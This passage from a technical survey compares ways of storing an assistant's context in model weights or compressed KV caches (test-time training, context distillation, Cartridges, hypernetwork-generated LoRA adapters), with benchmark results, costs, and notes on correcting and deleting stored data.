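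Bansal and colleagues estimate that in test-time training, updating all the weights once on the playbook takes about as much computation as generating 12,000 tokens, or 1.2 for each token of context. If generated tokens cost $5 per million, one update costs $0.06, six times the price of reading the playbook without caching, and most methods make several updates. The system can spread this cost by keeping the updated weights for many questions about the same document, but it can't use a prompt cache computed with the old weights.

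TTT-E2E moves much of the computation to the original training, which is slower than usual, but it then uses the same amount of compute per token however long the text gets. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a post by the method's developers, reports that it runs 35 times faster than full attention at two million tokens.

### Context distillation

A shop with a playbook that works may want to keep its effect without paying for its tokens. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a context as it did with it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, describe the standard procedure, which uses two copies of the same model:

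1. A model writes a varied set of questions x about the context c.
2. The first copy, the teacher, reads c and answers each question. Call its answer y.
3. The second copy, the student, receives the question without c. The software records the probabilities it gives to every possible token at each position in y.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
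5. The developer puts the student into service without c.

If θ is the teacher's fixed weights and θ′ the student's, the loss is the average over all questions of

Σ_t KL( p(· | c, x, y₁ … y_t₋₁; θ) ‖ p(· | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁; θ′) )

Suppose the question is how long customers have to return a kettle. With the policy in its context, the teacher gives "14" a probability of 95% and "30" a probability of 5%. The student, relying on its old training, gives them 20% and 80%. The KL divergence at that token is 1.34. If training moves the student to 90% and 10%, the divergence falls to 0.02.

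In this procedure, the student learns from the teacher's answers, but once deployed, it has to continue its own. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore have the student write the answers and the teacher supply probabilities for them, as in the self-distillation tests on the 2025 disasters. They also reverse the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which penalizes the student most for tokens that it considers likely and the teacher doesn't.

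They tried this on notes that models had written about their own earlier attempts, in a process much like the one that produces ACE's playbook. For mathematics, the notes could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The researchers kept the set of notes that worked best on validation problems and trained the student for 50 steps. Accuracy on new problems was as follows:

| Task and model | No notes | Notes in context | Ordinary distillation | Student writes the answers |
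|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

Frozen Lake and Sokoban are simple grid games. The student models did slightly better than models given the notes in their context, perhaps because the students were also trained on similar problems. On a separate test of instruction following, Qwen3-8B's score fell only slightly, from 81.3% to 80.8%. The notes consisted of general advice, and Saka's experiments also suggest that distillation works better for rules and behaviour than for single facts.

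A distilled model can be harder to steer with text afterwards. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave distilled students the context they had learned from. This lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, and often turned right answers into wrong ones. The usual loss trains only the student's behaviour without the context, so it doesn't keep the student's behaviour stable when the context is present.

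They propose a second loss term that rewards the student for giving the same answer with and without the context. In 12 of the 14 combinations, this reduced the share of right answers that became wrong when the context was added, and the average reduction was 7.2 percentage points. But the shop would normally put text back into the prompt because something had changed, and a model trained to give the same answer with or without its old instructions might also respond less to a corrected version of them.

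### Trained KV caches

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and compress the document into a small KV cache. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) starts with the keys and values of the document's first few hundred or few thousand tokens, then tunes them much as Context Tuning does.

A cache trained to predict the document's own text reproduced the document perfectly but answered other kinds of questions badly. The researchers therefore had the model talk to itself about short sections of the document, prompted by general requests such as to summarize or to ask a question, and trained the cache on these conversations using the context-distillation loss. These caches matched the quality of reading the full document with 38.6 times less memory on average. A server with many users, each working on a different document, could produce text 26.4 times as fast.

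The method also works for documents longer than the context window. A Llama model with a 128,000-token window translated from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a cache trained on a 484,000-token textbook. It translated about as well as it did when reading a version of the book shortened by hand to 60,000 tokens.

Training one such cache for a model with 8 billion weights took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips. That is worthwhile only for documents that many people ask about. Eyuboglu and colleagues also stored documents in LoRA adapters for comparison. As the adapters grew, the model's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With larger caches, it fell only to 54.3%.

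Some documents compress much better than others. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained a separate cache for each document in several collections. These are Qwen3-8B's scores when it received the right document or the right cache:

| Documents | Nothing | Full text | Cache, 10 times smaller | Cache, 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5% | 87.4% | 80.1% | 77.3% |
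| Stories and articles | 43.6% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| Technical support notes | 21.1% | 74.7% | 75.2% | 74.7% |
| Financial reports | 2.9% | 66.8% | 50.7% | 23.0% |

The financial reports contain tables full of figures, and even caches half the size of the text lost four points. The shop could probably compress its repair guides this way, but should keep its price list as text.

Combining caches is also difficult. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that two separately trained caches worked together without further training. But when Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 at once, accuracy on five-way multiple-choice questions about the patient records fell to 26.0%, close to guessing. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when they trained the caches together, so that the model learned to find the right one.

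A search program can also choose which caches to load. On the patient records, loading the caches for ten search results gave 76.5% accuracy and took up the space of 566 tokens. Retrieving ordinary text reached at most 75.4% and used 9,860 tokens. On the technical support notes, where answers often depend on exact wording, retrieving text did slightly better (73.2% against 71.0%). The caches save memory during use but need a lot of storage. For the 20 patient records, caches a tenth as long as the text take up more than 3 GB, while the text would fit in about 1 MB.

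### Adapters generated from documents

Distillation and trained caches both require a separate training run for each document. To avoid this, Charakorn and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork reads a document once and produces a LoRA adapter. They trained it on many documents with the context-distillation loss, so it learned to predict roughly what distillation would have produced.

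On one set of long documents, the hypernetwork took 0.2 seconds per document, and the adapted model reached 85.7% of the score it got with the text in its context. Ordinary distillation with 25 generated questions took 465 seconds and reached 74.5%. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation to overtake their method with hundreds or thousands of questions per document, but to take much longer. The model needed less than 100 MB of extra memory to answer a question with the adapter, compared with around 1 GB with the document in its context.

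These results compare adapters with rereading the document, but prompt caching is the more realistic alternative. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares adapters with prompt caching, using Qwen3-4B and documents of 2,048 tokens. CLIK is the paper's own hypernetwork, and CLIK-B is a version that generates only the part of the adapter that varies most between documents. The last column is the average F1 score on six question-answering tests.

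| Method | Preparation per document | Storage per document | Wait for first token | Memory for 32 requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no caching | none | none | 185 ms | 19.2 GB | 50.4 |
| Text, with prompt caching | 182 ms | 288 MiB | 3.7 ms | 19.2 GB | 50.4 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 282 ms | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms | 15.9 GB | 13.6 |
| CLIK | 427 ms | 40.5 MiB | 3.5 ms | 13.6 GB | 30.0 |
| CLIK-B | 204 ms | 2.8 MiB | 3.3 ms | 12.0 GB | 26.4 |

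Once the provider caches the prompt, adapters hardly shorten the wait, but they do save memory. In this test, the model also generated text about 60% faster with CLIK when it handled 32 documents at once. However, its score fell from 50.4 to 30.0, compared with 16.8 with no document. SnapKV, which keeps only the most useful 256 tokens of the ordinary KV cache, scored 39.4 with even less memory, but it has to choose those tokens again for each question.

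Doc-to-LoRA did far worse here than in the original paper, partly because Zhong and colleagues retrained it on different data and asked for very short answers. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, its answers contained 79% of the expected words, compared with 90% when the model read the text. They also contained many other words, which lowered the F1 score. CLIK was not trained with such instructions either, so its score probably understates how much it had stored.

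The tests with invented and altered facts are therefore more informative. The model correctly answered 91.4% of questions about fictional people and places with the text in context and 67.4% with a CLIK adapter. When a document contradicted a well-known fact, the model followed the document 84.7% of the time with the text in context and 56.1% with the adapter. The shop's 14-day rule also contradicts what its assistant learned earlier, so keeping the rule in an adapter would be risky.

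Training the hypernetworks also takes a lot of compute. CLIK took 39,100 GPU-hours and CLIK-B took 10,300. The provider can reuse a trained hypernetwork for every later document, but would have to train a new one for a different base model.

### Inspection, correction and deletion

If a customer asks the shop to erase her data, staff can search the assistant's notes for her name and delete the line. Zhang and colleagues mention this advantage of readable contexts, both for complying with privacy law and for removing advice that an expert finds wrong. A fine-tuned model has no such line to delete, so to be sure that her data is gone, the shop would have to return to an earlier version of the model and train it again without the data.

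Separate adapters and caches are easier to manage because an operator can discard one and rebuild it, while a single cache for the whole collection would need complete retraining after any change. Hardalov and colleagues found some evidence that discarding a cache removes its information. When they loaded a random selection of patient caches, accuracy on questions about the missing patients was 27% to 31%, no better than with no records. They also warn that private information inside a cache is hard to audit or redact, and that it is unclear how much of it someone could extract.

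Small corrections are difficult as well. Zhong and colleagues tried to update an adapter by giving their hypernetwork the old adapter and only the latest exchange in a conversation. The score on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2, probably because the hypernetwork had learned to process text, not adapters. Generating a new adapter from the document and the whole conversation worked, but by the fifth exchange it took 564 milliseconds per reply instead of 109.

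Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the text as the master copy. *vSFT* (2026) points out that with a hypernetwork, people can store and edit the material in ordinary language and turn it into an adapter only when they need it. The shop could then correct a policy in the text and generate a new adapter in under a second, though staff would still have to test whether the adapter reflected the change. Questions that draw on several documents also need a way to combine adapters. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes merging the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents to produce a single adapter.

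Keeping some context as text may work better than moving all of it into weights. *SkillCore* (2026) trains reusable procedures into an agent's weights but leaves task-specific skills available as text. In the NVIDIA post, TTT-E2E's developers defend a similar division, comparing weight updates to changing a person's brain and retrieval to looking things up in a notepad. They expect the notepad to remain useful when details matter, as with a long shopping list, but think productivity depends mostly on the brain.

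TTT-E2E failed to recall a hidden pass key, which supports the first part of this view. The claim that the weights matter more rests on the analogy with people. But agents that learned from their own work gained more on average from records in the context than from reinforcement learning.
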